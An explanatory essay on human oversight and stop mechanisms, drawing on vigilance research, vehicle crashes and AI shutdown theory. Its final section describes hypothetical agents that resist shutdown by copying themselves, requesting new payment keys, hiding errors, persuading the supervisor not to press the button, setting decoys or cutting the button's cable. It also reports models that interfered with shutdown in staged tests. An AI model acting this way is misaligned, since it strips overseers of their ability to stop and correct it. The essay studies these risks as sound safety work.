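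Such inaction seems to be unusual. Perez cites research on CCTV footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that on 31 July a woman's clothing got caught in the same escalator and a fellow rider pressed the stop button. She escaped with a hand injury. The neighbouring City of Cambridge advises riders in *Escalator Safety* (2026) to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator, so that they don't have to search for one in an emergency.

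### Why watching is hard

Unlike a rider, who meets an emergency by chance, a supervisor has to watch for one all day, and most of the time nothing happens. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) drew on this work to argue that even a motivated person can't watch a quiet display effectively for much more than half an hour. The shop's clerk has an eight-hour shift and may work for months without seeing a real fault.

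Supervisors also learn to trust a machine that is usually right. If the agent gets 999 refunds out of 1,000 right, a clerk who approves everything unread will be right just as often and finish much sooner. Psychologists call this drop in attention automation complacency. A related tendency, automation bias, is to trust a machine's output over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, some people in a simulated cockpit had a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. They did worse than people without the aid, missing problems it failed to flag and sometimes following its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

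Improving an agent can make its supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose the agent makes ten bad refunds in a thousand and the clerk catches eight, so two get through. A better version makes only one in a thousand, but the clerk, now less alert, catches it only 40% of the time. On average, the clerk now catches 0.4 bad refunds per thousand and 0.6 get through. Fewer bad refunds get through than before, but only because the agent makes fewer mistakes.

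Bainbridge's best-known point is that operators' skills fade when automation takes away their practice. Experienced operators in a process plant could move it to a new setting with a few smooth actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshot and had to keep correcting. Automation handles the routine work but leaves the operator to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling itself takes time. *The ironies of automation*, a review of published cases some thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems remained. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the same ideas to office workers who monitor AI agents.

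Stopping an AI system usually takes less skill than taking over from it. A driver whose car gives up control has to steer it, while a shop clerk overseeing automated refunds only has to press a button, provided the shop has already worked out a safe state for the system to stop in. The clerk still needs enough practice with refunds to recognise a bad one.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured reactions most thoroughly in drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. It measured the time from a warning or the appearance of a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean across 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.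 At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 79 metres in 2.72 seconds.

The longest time, about 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry, so they may not have needed that long. In urgent situations, the average was 2.25 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, while looking at something that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds.

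Real drivers are probably slower than these figures suggest, since volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to happen. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) also cautions that the figures are averages, so individuals could be much slower, and that a quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

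| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object, and each change discards her earlier positions | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, after which an attentive driver could be expected to see her | Is looking down |
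| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

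The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had been streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She had completed the same test route 73 times.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The operator had to brake hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve to stop before reaching Herzberg. That is less than the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers, so some alert drivers would probably have braked too late to stop completely. Braking late would still have reduced the speed of the impact or given her time to walk clear.

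Uber relied on this narrow margin as its main protection. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software delayed braking for a second without alerting the operator. It would not brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

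Uber had put two operators in each car and then removed one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. After the crash, it restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking switched on.

### Pilots who have the time and the training

Airline pilots are well trained, and they often have more time than the operator in Tempe did. If an aircraft approaches the runway too fast, too high or badly lined up, the approach is unstable, and airline policy generally requires the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. About 4% of approaches are unstable, but crews go around in only about 3% of those, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

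In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) surveyed pilots and their managers to find out why. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and underestimated the risk, and managers seldom followed up when crews broke the rule. Experience presumably reinforces the habit, because nearly all of the 388 landings end well.

Some of the pilots may be right to continue the approach. Blajev and Curtis accept that existing guidance may require go-arounds on approaches that carry very little risk, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one go-around out of ten. The estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents also looks too high, because it takes the 83% of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) that a go-around could have avoided and applies that share to all approach and landing accidents. But even if the true figure is half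 that, crews are neglecting one of the most useful stops in aviation.

### Time needed and time available

The clerk's times below are those assumed earlier for the refund shop. Nobody seems to have studied people supervising office agents as thoroughly as Zhang and colleagues studied drivers, so a real shop would have to measure its own clerks' times.

| System | Time available | Time a person needs | Can a person stop it in time? |
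|---|---|---|---|
| Car in Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds | 2.25 seconds on average in urgent tests | Sometimes |
| Knight Capital's router | Under a second before it passed its $2 million limit | Minutes | No, though a stop after five minutes would have avoided most of the loss |
| Refund agent that pays at once | About 4 minutes before losses reach $50,000 | 45 minutes | No |
| Refund agent with a one-hour hold on payments | 60 minutes before any money leaves | 45 minutes | Yes, with 15 minutes to spare |

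The 45 minutes applies only if a clerk is watching. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents as working with only limited or intermittent human oversight. If a supervisor checks once an hour, an average of 30 minutes passes before they see the problem, which adds to the 45.

### What helps

The most dependable remedy is an automatic stop that a person must release. If a counter halts the refund agent after it pays out $10,000 in refunds within an hour, a clerk who is asleep or distracted keeps customers waiting instead of losing the shop more money. The clerk can then take as long as necessary to decide whether to restart the agent. This fails if the clerk releases every stop out of habit, so the shop should make the clerk check a few of the refunds first.

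Slower operation also helps, although people use up part of the extra time by reacting more slowly. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with three seconds before the system reached its limit took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took 3.04. The four extra seconds therefore left drivers with about two more seconds after taking over.

Alarms work better when people can hear or feel them. In a few studies, people took over about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or a vibration than with a visual signal alone. Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts could be the most effective improvement for unstable approaches. But an alarm for rare faults produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the refund agent is faulty in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of the faulty hours but also sounds in 1% of the normal ones. About ten out of eleven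 alarms will be false, and a clerk who has dismissed ten false alarms is likely to dismiss the next one even if it is real.

Practice shortens reaction times. Drivers who faced two takeovers in the same experiment reacted a full second faster the second time. For people who watch a screen, planting faults may be a better exercise. Airport security does this by projecting fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, which gives screeners something to find and shows their employer how much they miss. The shop could add made-up fraudulent refunds to the clerk's queue and block them from being paid.

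Supervisors also need fewer systems to watch. If a clerk takes 30 seconds to check one agent and has 20 agents, the clerk checks each one every ten minutes. A fault runs for five minutes on average before the clerk sees it, which costs $60,000 at $200 a second. With four agents, the average delay is one minute and the cost is $12,000. A second supervisor can help, but only if each has a definite share of the work. Otherwise each may rely on the other, as the riders at Davis station may have done.

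### When a human stop is a formality

A human stop is useful when harm builds up over minutes or hours, the supervisor can see it, and nobody punishes a reasonable false alarm. People can also notice damage that no automatic limit covers. For example, a clerk who reads a few of the agent's emails might spot a leak of customers' addresses, which the refund counter would not detect. For harm that arrives within a second or two, the shop should rely on automatic limits and treat any human intervention as extra protection.

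Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents and finds three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safe. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that people can oversee that algorithm.

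The shop can get such evidence from its planted refunds. If the clerk catches 90 out of 100, the safety case can include the clerk as a safeguard, but if the clerk catches only five, the approval step is a formality, however conscientious the clerk is. The workload alone may show whether the clerk can catch bad refunds, because a clerk who must approve 400 refunds an hour has nine seconds for each.

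A person whose oversight is only a formality may still take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator with little real control can absorb the blame and so protect the company and its technology. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that prosecutors did not charge Uber or its officials over the Tempe crash. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

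Her case only partly fits Elish's idea, because she had working brakes and chose to watch a show. But Uber gave her a task that the NTSB said humans are "very poor" at, and then removed the second operator and the automatic braking that could have made up for it. The clerk with nine seconds per refund is a clearer example. If a $5,000 fraud gets through, the log will show the clerk's approval, even though the shop set a pace too fast for anyone to read the complaint.

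## When does stopping cause harm of its own?

Stopping the refund agent needlessly does little damage, since it only delays some customers' money by an hour. Stopping some other systems does serious damage, and anything that makes a stop faster, more sensitive or easier to reach also makes a needless stop more likely. An airline or a hospital can fairly object that a stop adds another way for things to go wrong, and that it may kill people who would have been fine if the system had kept running.

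### Nothing safe to drop into

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its automation can only hand control to something else, usually the pilots. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The French accident investigators' 2012 report describes how the startled crew pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and never recovered. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

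Stopping a system can cause harm when the conditions it was handling continue, which is also why a chemical plant has to shut down in a set order. A patient on a ventilator may suffer brain damage within minutes if it stops. The harm can also be less direct. If an AI system that sorts a hospital's emergency referrals halts on a busy night, there may be too few staff to work through the queue by hand. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may be hit by the driver behind.

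Makers of driverless cars call the best stop available the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. It depends on the vehicle and the fault. In examples from Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder of a highway, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt on the spot.

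Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that when a car stops in a "minimal risk condition", that condition is only the least risky one available at the time and isn't necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might make such a stop, and find that regulations barely cover what happens next. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving a car on a narrow shoulder and sending it back into traffic with a fault, when neither is acceptable.

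Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes comparing a car's stop with the best one that the road and the rest of the vehicle allow, even if the driving system can't manage it. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, for example, the car may have to stop in its lane although the shoulder beside it is empty. Under the proposal, this counts as a failure of the driving system even if stopping there was sensible in the circumstances. If the car were judged only against what its driving system could manage, a car that could only stop in its lane would always meet the standard.

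### The car that moved again

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco stopped and then set off to find a better place to stop, with a woman trapped underneath it. A human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the path of the car, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, draws this timeline from it:

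| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and wrongly registered a side collision |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected, with the car already moving |
| 5.8 | It detected that a wheel was slipping and began to slow |
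| 8.8 | It stopped for good |

In those last seven seconds, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the decision to move: the car had lost track of the woman, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and misjudged its own position. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

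California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The agency said in its order that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Cruise's lawyers found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but never pointed out the dragging.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) counts this crash among the harms that driverless cars cause by stopping. The timeline suggests that the harm came from moving again, since the car was right to stop at first and the dragging began when it left that stop. Earlier problems with stopping may still have contributed. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars had stopped at once in the city's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. Koopman suspects, plausibly, that criticism of such incidents encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared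 the road quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even under pressure to keep traffic moving.

### Eight hundred cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so some cars sat waiting on streets already jammed.

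Waymo reported 1,593 stops in the affected area in its filing to the state regulator. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 cars entered the area, so on average each stopped about twice. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had causes other than the dark signals, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the signals' effect.

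A small number of the stops caused most of the harm. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, records that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, so even if all of them had been on duty and covering only San Francisco, each would have had more than eleven cars to look after. The effect on emergency services may have been larger, since San Francisco told the regulator that its records can't give a complete picture.

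In March 2026, a "system failure" stopped at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, Reuters (2026) reports. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. In Austin, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered it away. By July, NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

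Cruise's car should have requested human confirmation before moving, but Waymo's cars requested it too often. After a collision, a car can reasonably wait for a reply, because moving may be deadly and collisions are rare enough for remote staff to keep up. A power cut, however, produces thousands of dark signals in one evening, and most are easy to cross. Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to an outage, so cars no longer need to request confirmation at each dark signal.

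### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that stopping now would avert, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

If stopping costs $50,000 and $5 million is at stake, a 1% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify stopping. People who wait until they are fairly sure will therefore often wait far too long.

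H includes only harm still to come, so money already lost is no reason to stop. C includes everyone's losses, so a robotaxi company that counts only its own will underestimate C when its stalled car blocks an ambulance. C can also rise faster than the number of systems stopped. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could obstruct the response to an earthquake or a flood.

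Checking an alarm before stopping the system is sometimes less expensive than stopping immediately. Suppose the alarm is real with probability p, a real fault does r dollars of harm per minute, a conclusive check takes t minutes, and a stop costs C dollars. Checking first adds an expected loss of prt and saves an expected (1 − p)C by avoiding needless stops. For the refund agent, r is $12,000. If a check takes five minutes and one alarm in eleven is real, as in the earlier example, checking first adds an expected loss of about $5,500. The clerk should stop the agent before checking if a stop costs the shop $2,000, but check first if it costs $50,000.

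When a stop can kill, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. Suppose a ventilator develops a software fault that will kill the patient half the time if nobody intervenes, but switching the machine off with nobody at the bedside kills nine times in ten. The threshold C/H is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. No probability exceeds 1, so even a certain fault doesn't justify switching off. Preparing for the stop can change this. If a nurse at the bedside with a hand-squeezed breathing bag cuts the risk of switching off to one in a thousand, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and a mere suspicion of the same fault justifies switching off.

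People can't use the rule to settle a dispute about its inputs. Someone could justify almost any stop by setting H at a trillion dollars, or refuse every stop by insisting that p is zero. Both are harder to do when people have agreed on the figures beforehand.

### Ten false alarms for every real one

By this arithmetic, the shop should tolerate many false alarms. If one alarm in eleven is real and a real fault would cost $540,000, stopping every time is worthwhile as long as each stop costs less than about $49,000. At $2,000 each, eleven stops cost $22,000 and prevent a $540,000 loss.

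The night clerk, however, mostly sees pointless interruptions, and people who get too many of those tend to switch off whatever is causing them. Eleven workers died when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. Its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the general alarm no longer sounded automatically, because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at night. Uber's engineers delayed their test car's braking by a second for a similar reason.

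If each false alarm carries a 5% chance that somebody disables the shop's automatic stop, the chance that it is still enabled after ten false alarms is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A false alarm therefore does harm beyond the interruption, because it makes the stop less likely to work when it is next needed.

Requiring two separate signals before a halt greatly reduces false halts. The shop's alarm catches 99% of faulty hours and sounds in 1% of normal ones. If a second alarm is equally good and errs independently, the pair catches 98% of faults, and about nine in ten of its alarms are real. But two alarms that read the same refund total aren't independent. One could track the total while the other looks for many complaints with nearly identical wording. The shop can also have any disabled stop turn back on automatically at the next shift.

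### Wrong hands, wrong engine

If anyone can trigger a stop quickly, so can people who want to cause trouble. In August 2023 somebody broadcast the radio signal that orders Polish trains to make an emergency stop, and about 20 trains halted near Szczecin. The signal was three tones with no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could send it. The stops caused delays but no injuries, because trains are fairly safe when they stand still. An unauthenticated stop signal in a system that controls ventilators could kill patients.

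An operator can cause harm by stopping the wrong thing. In January 1989, one engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 began to vibrate badly, and the crew mistakenly shut down the other one. The vibration then eased by coincidence, which seemed to confirm their choice. The damaged engine failed on the approach to landing, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. A stop control should therefore show exactly what it has stopped and what is still running, because an apparent improvement is poor evidence that the operator stopped the right thing.

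A stop does more harm when many organisations rely on the same provider. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. The crash was accidental, but a deliberate stop would have affected the hospitals in the same way. Customers of an AI company could lose a service just as suddenly, as they did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises organisations to plan for such a loss.

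A provider is also slower to stop a model that many customers depend on. Suppose a fault in a model threatens $5 million of harm, and withdrawing the model would cost fifty refund shops $2,000 each, or $100,000 in total. A 2% chance that the fault is real then justifies the withdrawal. If a hospital that relies on the same model would lose another $2 million, the threshold rises to 42%. The shops then keep losing money because the hospital has no substitute for the model.

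### Making stops cheaper

Most of these harms depend on how people have prepared, so the best reply to the objection is to lower C. Instead of withdrawing the model from everyone, the provider in that example can block payment requests, or cut off only the fifty shops, without affecting the hospital. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend this kind of narrow restriction. Starting with a mild step, such as throttling, also lowers C.

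A fallback service takes over the work that can't wait. It shouldn't run on the same model or provider as the system it replaces, and it needs enough capacity. If the refund agent handles 400 cases an hour and the staff can manage 40, the shop has to decide in advance which 40 come first. Waymo's remote assistants were a fallback sized for ordinary days, and the official who led the city's hearing wanted the company to be able to call in far more in an emergency. Spare capacity costs money even when nobody uses it, which is probably why companies keep so little.

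Manual operation works as a fallback only if people practise it. Skills fade when a machine does the work, as Bainbridge warned, and the crash of Flight 447 followed a handover to pilots who weren't ready. A hospital could run one shift a month without its AI system and count how many patients the staff can treat. The shop could run the same test with refunds on a quiet day.

Finally, the number of people needed to order a stop should depend on how much the stop would disrupt. Any one person on duty should be able to pause the refund agent, because waiting ten minutes for a second person would cost $120,000 during a real fault and prevent only a little inconvenience during a false alarm. Withdrawing a model from thousands of customers, or halting a whole fleet of cars, should normally take two people. One of them can make the narrow stop first to limit the damage while they confer.

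A second person protects well against a malicious or hasty colleague, but less well against a shared misreading. In the Kegworth air crash, the two pilots agreed to shut down the wrong engine. The second person should look at the original readings before hearing the first person's interpretation.

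## Would an AI system let itself be switched off?

An AI system may keep running after people press the stop button if it has both a reason to avoid being stopped and a way to do so. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that staying on helps with most goals. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". By this argument, a system that pursues almost any goal well has a reason to stay on, even without a survival instinct.

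Suppose the refund agent's goal is to close as many cases as possible by midnight. If the clerk halts it at nine, it closes fewer, so requesting a new payment key or starting a copy of itself would serve the goal, even though nobody programmed it to value its own existence. "Goal" and "prefer" needn't imply feelings here. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, treats such words as descriptions of how an agent acts.

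*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also gives a mathematical version of the argument. It describes an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Only the rooms lead to further choices. If there are eleven possible final outcomes, one of which is being shut down, and the agent's goal ranks them at random, then shutdown has a one in eleven chance of ranking first.

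However, developers don't pick goals at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a related proof for treating every goal consistent with an agent's training as equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, because it never met an albino snake in training. Real models generalise better than that. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect people's wishes. So Omohundro identifies a reason for an agent to stay on, but doesn't show that this reason will outweigh the agent's other reasons. Some models have interfered with shutdown in staged tests, but these tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

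### The off-switch game

An agent may also have a reason to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model in which a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the refund agent is considering an unusual refund. The refund has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the shop, because it keeps a good customer, and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. The clerk knows which of the two values is correct.

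| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Let the clerk decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Letting the clerk decide is best, and the agent doesn't need a rule about obedience to do so. The agent is trying to do what is better for the shop, and if the clerk stops the payment, then stopping it was better for the shop.

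Now suppose the clerk errs with probability e, either blocking a good refund or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. It is still worth deferring to a clerk who is wrong three times in ten, but not to one who decides by tossing a coin, because deferring is then worth only 1.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent should defer only to a person whose error rate is lower than the agent's own estimated chance of being wrong. An agent that is 99% sure a refund is right should therefore defer only to a clerk who errs less than 1% of the time. Few clerks are that reliable, so an overconfident agent has a reason to bypass nearly all of them. An agent that is certain of its fixed goal would defer only to someone who never errs.

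An AI system is sometimes right to act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

The possibility of a large loss can make it worthwhile for the agent to defer even to much less reliable people, but only if the agent takes that possibility into account. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to a payment being worth +10 and a 1% probability to the payment losing 500. Deferring to the clerk is then better than acting alone as long as the clerk errs less than about a third of the time.

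Developers can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent is less useful when it is more uncertain than the facts warrant, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options it has. For example, a refund agent that asks the clerk about every case saves the clerk no work.

### What the game leaves out

The result depends on the agent believing that a person's decision is good evidence of what the person wants. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, tests this with an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a user, Alice. The assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking her is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. That half-point advantage disappears if more than about 1.2% of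 answers mislead. An answer could mislead because the assistant mishears Alice or because she doesn't know what she wants.

Neth also distinguishes learning from a person's answer from deferring to it. In this example, listening to Alice does the assistant no harm if it remains free to ignore her, but that freedom weakens the off switch. If 2% of answers mislead, the assistant books the hotel whatever she says. An assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case may even prefer not to listen, because her answer could mislead it. Whether an assistant defers also depends on its prior beliefs, and getting those right may be as hard as specifying its goal correctly, which the game was meant to make unnecessary.

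A programmer's mistake can have the same effect. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases where an error in the agent's model of human values removes its reason to follow a shutdown command. If the programmers never included "customers' privacy" among the things the shop might value, the agent can't interpret a stop as evidence of a privacy problem. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on something smaller, such as one verified module.

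Better information doesn't reliably help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI that each know things the other doesn't. Telling either of them more can make the AI defer to the person more often or less often.

Even the way developers collect human judgments could weaken an AI system's deference to people. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people who rate a model's answers usually have to pick one of two, even when they can't compare them. They may then choose differently next time, which makes them look less rational than they are. In the off-switch game, the agent has less reason to obey a person who looks irrational. Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem.

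The game shows that an agent can have a reason to accept a stop without a rule requiring it to. It doesn't show that any real system has the right doubts, or is even trying to do what people want.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error might come to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, someone has to shut it down and bring it in. After enough wet days the robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

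Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate what each action is worth and revise the estimate after each step. Q-learning bases this revision on the best action available at the next step, even if a person prevented the robot from taking it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took next, even if a person forced it.

Suppose that carrying boxes is worth 10, sorting them is worth 8, and a trip that ends in an interruption is worth 2. If it rains half the time, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 10, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa assigns it a value of 6, the average of 10 and 2, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already unaffected by interruptions in this sense, while Sarsa needs a small change. The interruptions must also be infrequent enough for the robot to learn the uninterrupted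 task.

This removes a bad lesson from training, but it doesn't cover an agent that already understands what an off switch does and plans around it. Developers also can't assume that it applies to language models, because much of the reinforcement learning used to train them is like Sarsa in that it learns from the actions the model actually took.

### Making the agent indifferent

In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for more than an agent that tolerates being switched off. In Thorstad's summary of their conditions, a corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

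Designers can remove an agent's reason to resist by compensating it for being stopped, a method known as utility indifference. Suppose the refund agent expects to score 100 points if it stays on and 5 if it shuts down in an orderly way. Its designers add a correction of 95 points whenever someone presses the button. Both outcomes are now worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or pressing it.

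Unfortunately, the agent also gains nothing by keeping the button working. If the button breaks, the agent won't give up even one point to repair it, and it may cut the button's cable if the cable is in the way. It has no reason to give a sub-agent the same button either. Soares and colleagues recognised such gaps and didn't regard the problem as solved.

An agent can obey a shutdown order and still leave its sub-agents running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore distinguishes between whether the agent decides to obey and whether it and all its sub-agents have actually shut down.

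### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to design an agent that is both useful and easy to shut down. By the first, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. The theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

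The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can have a short life or a long one, finding between zero and five facts in either. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers the life with more facts when two lives are the same length, and its preferences are consistent and cover every pair, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to cause or prevent the pressing of the button.

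According to the third theorem, an agent that plans ahead will give up immediate gains to interfere with its shutdown. If the fact-finder would rather have 101 facts in the next period than 50 now, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, but the more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice.

Thornley doubts that training the agent not to block the clerk's button could provide real assurance. The agent might still hide its bad refunds, talk the clerk out of pressing the button or set up a decoy. Developers can train against each trick they think of, but they can't yet tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to resisting shutdown or just a list of forbidden tricks. They also can't measure how strong the aversion is, so an unusually large reward might overcome it.

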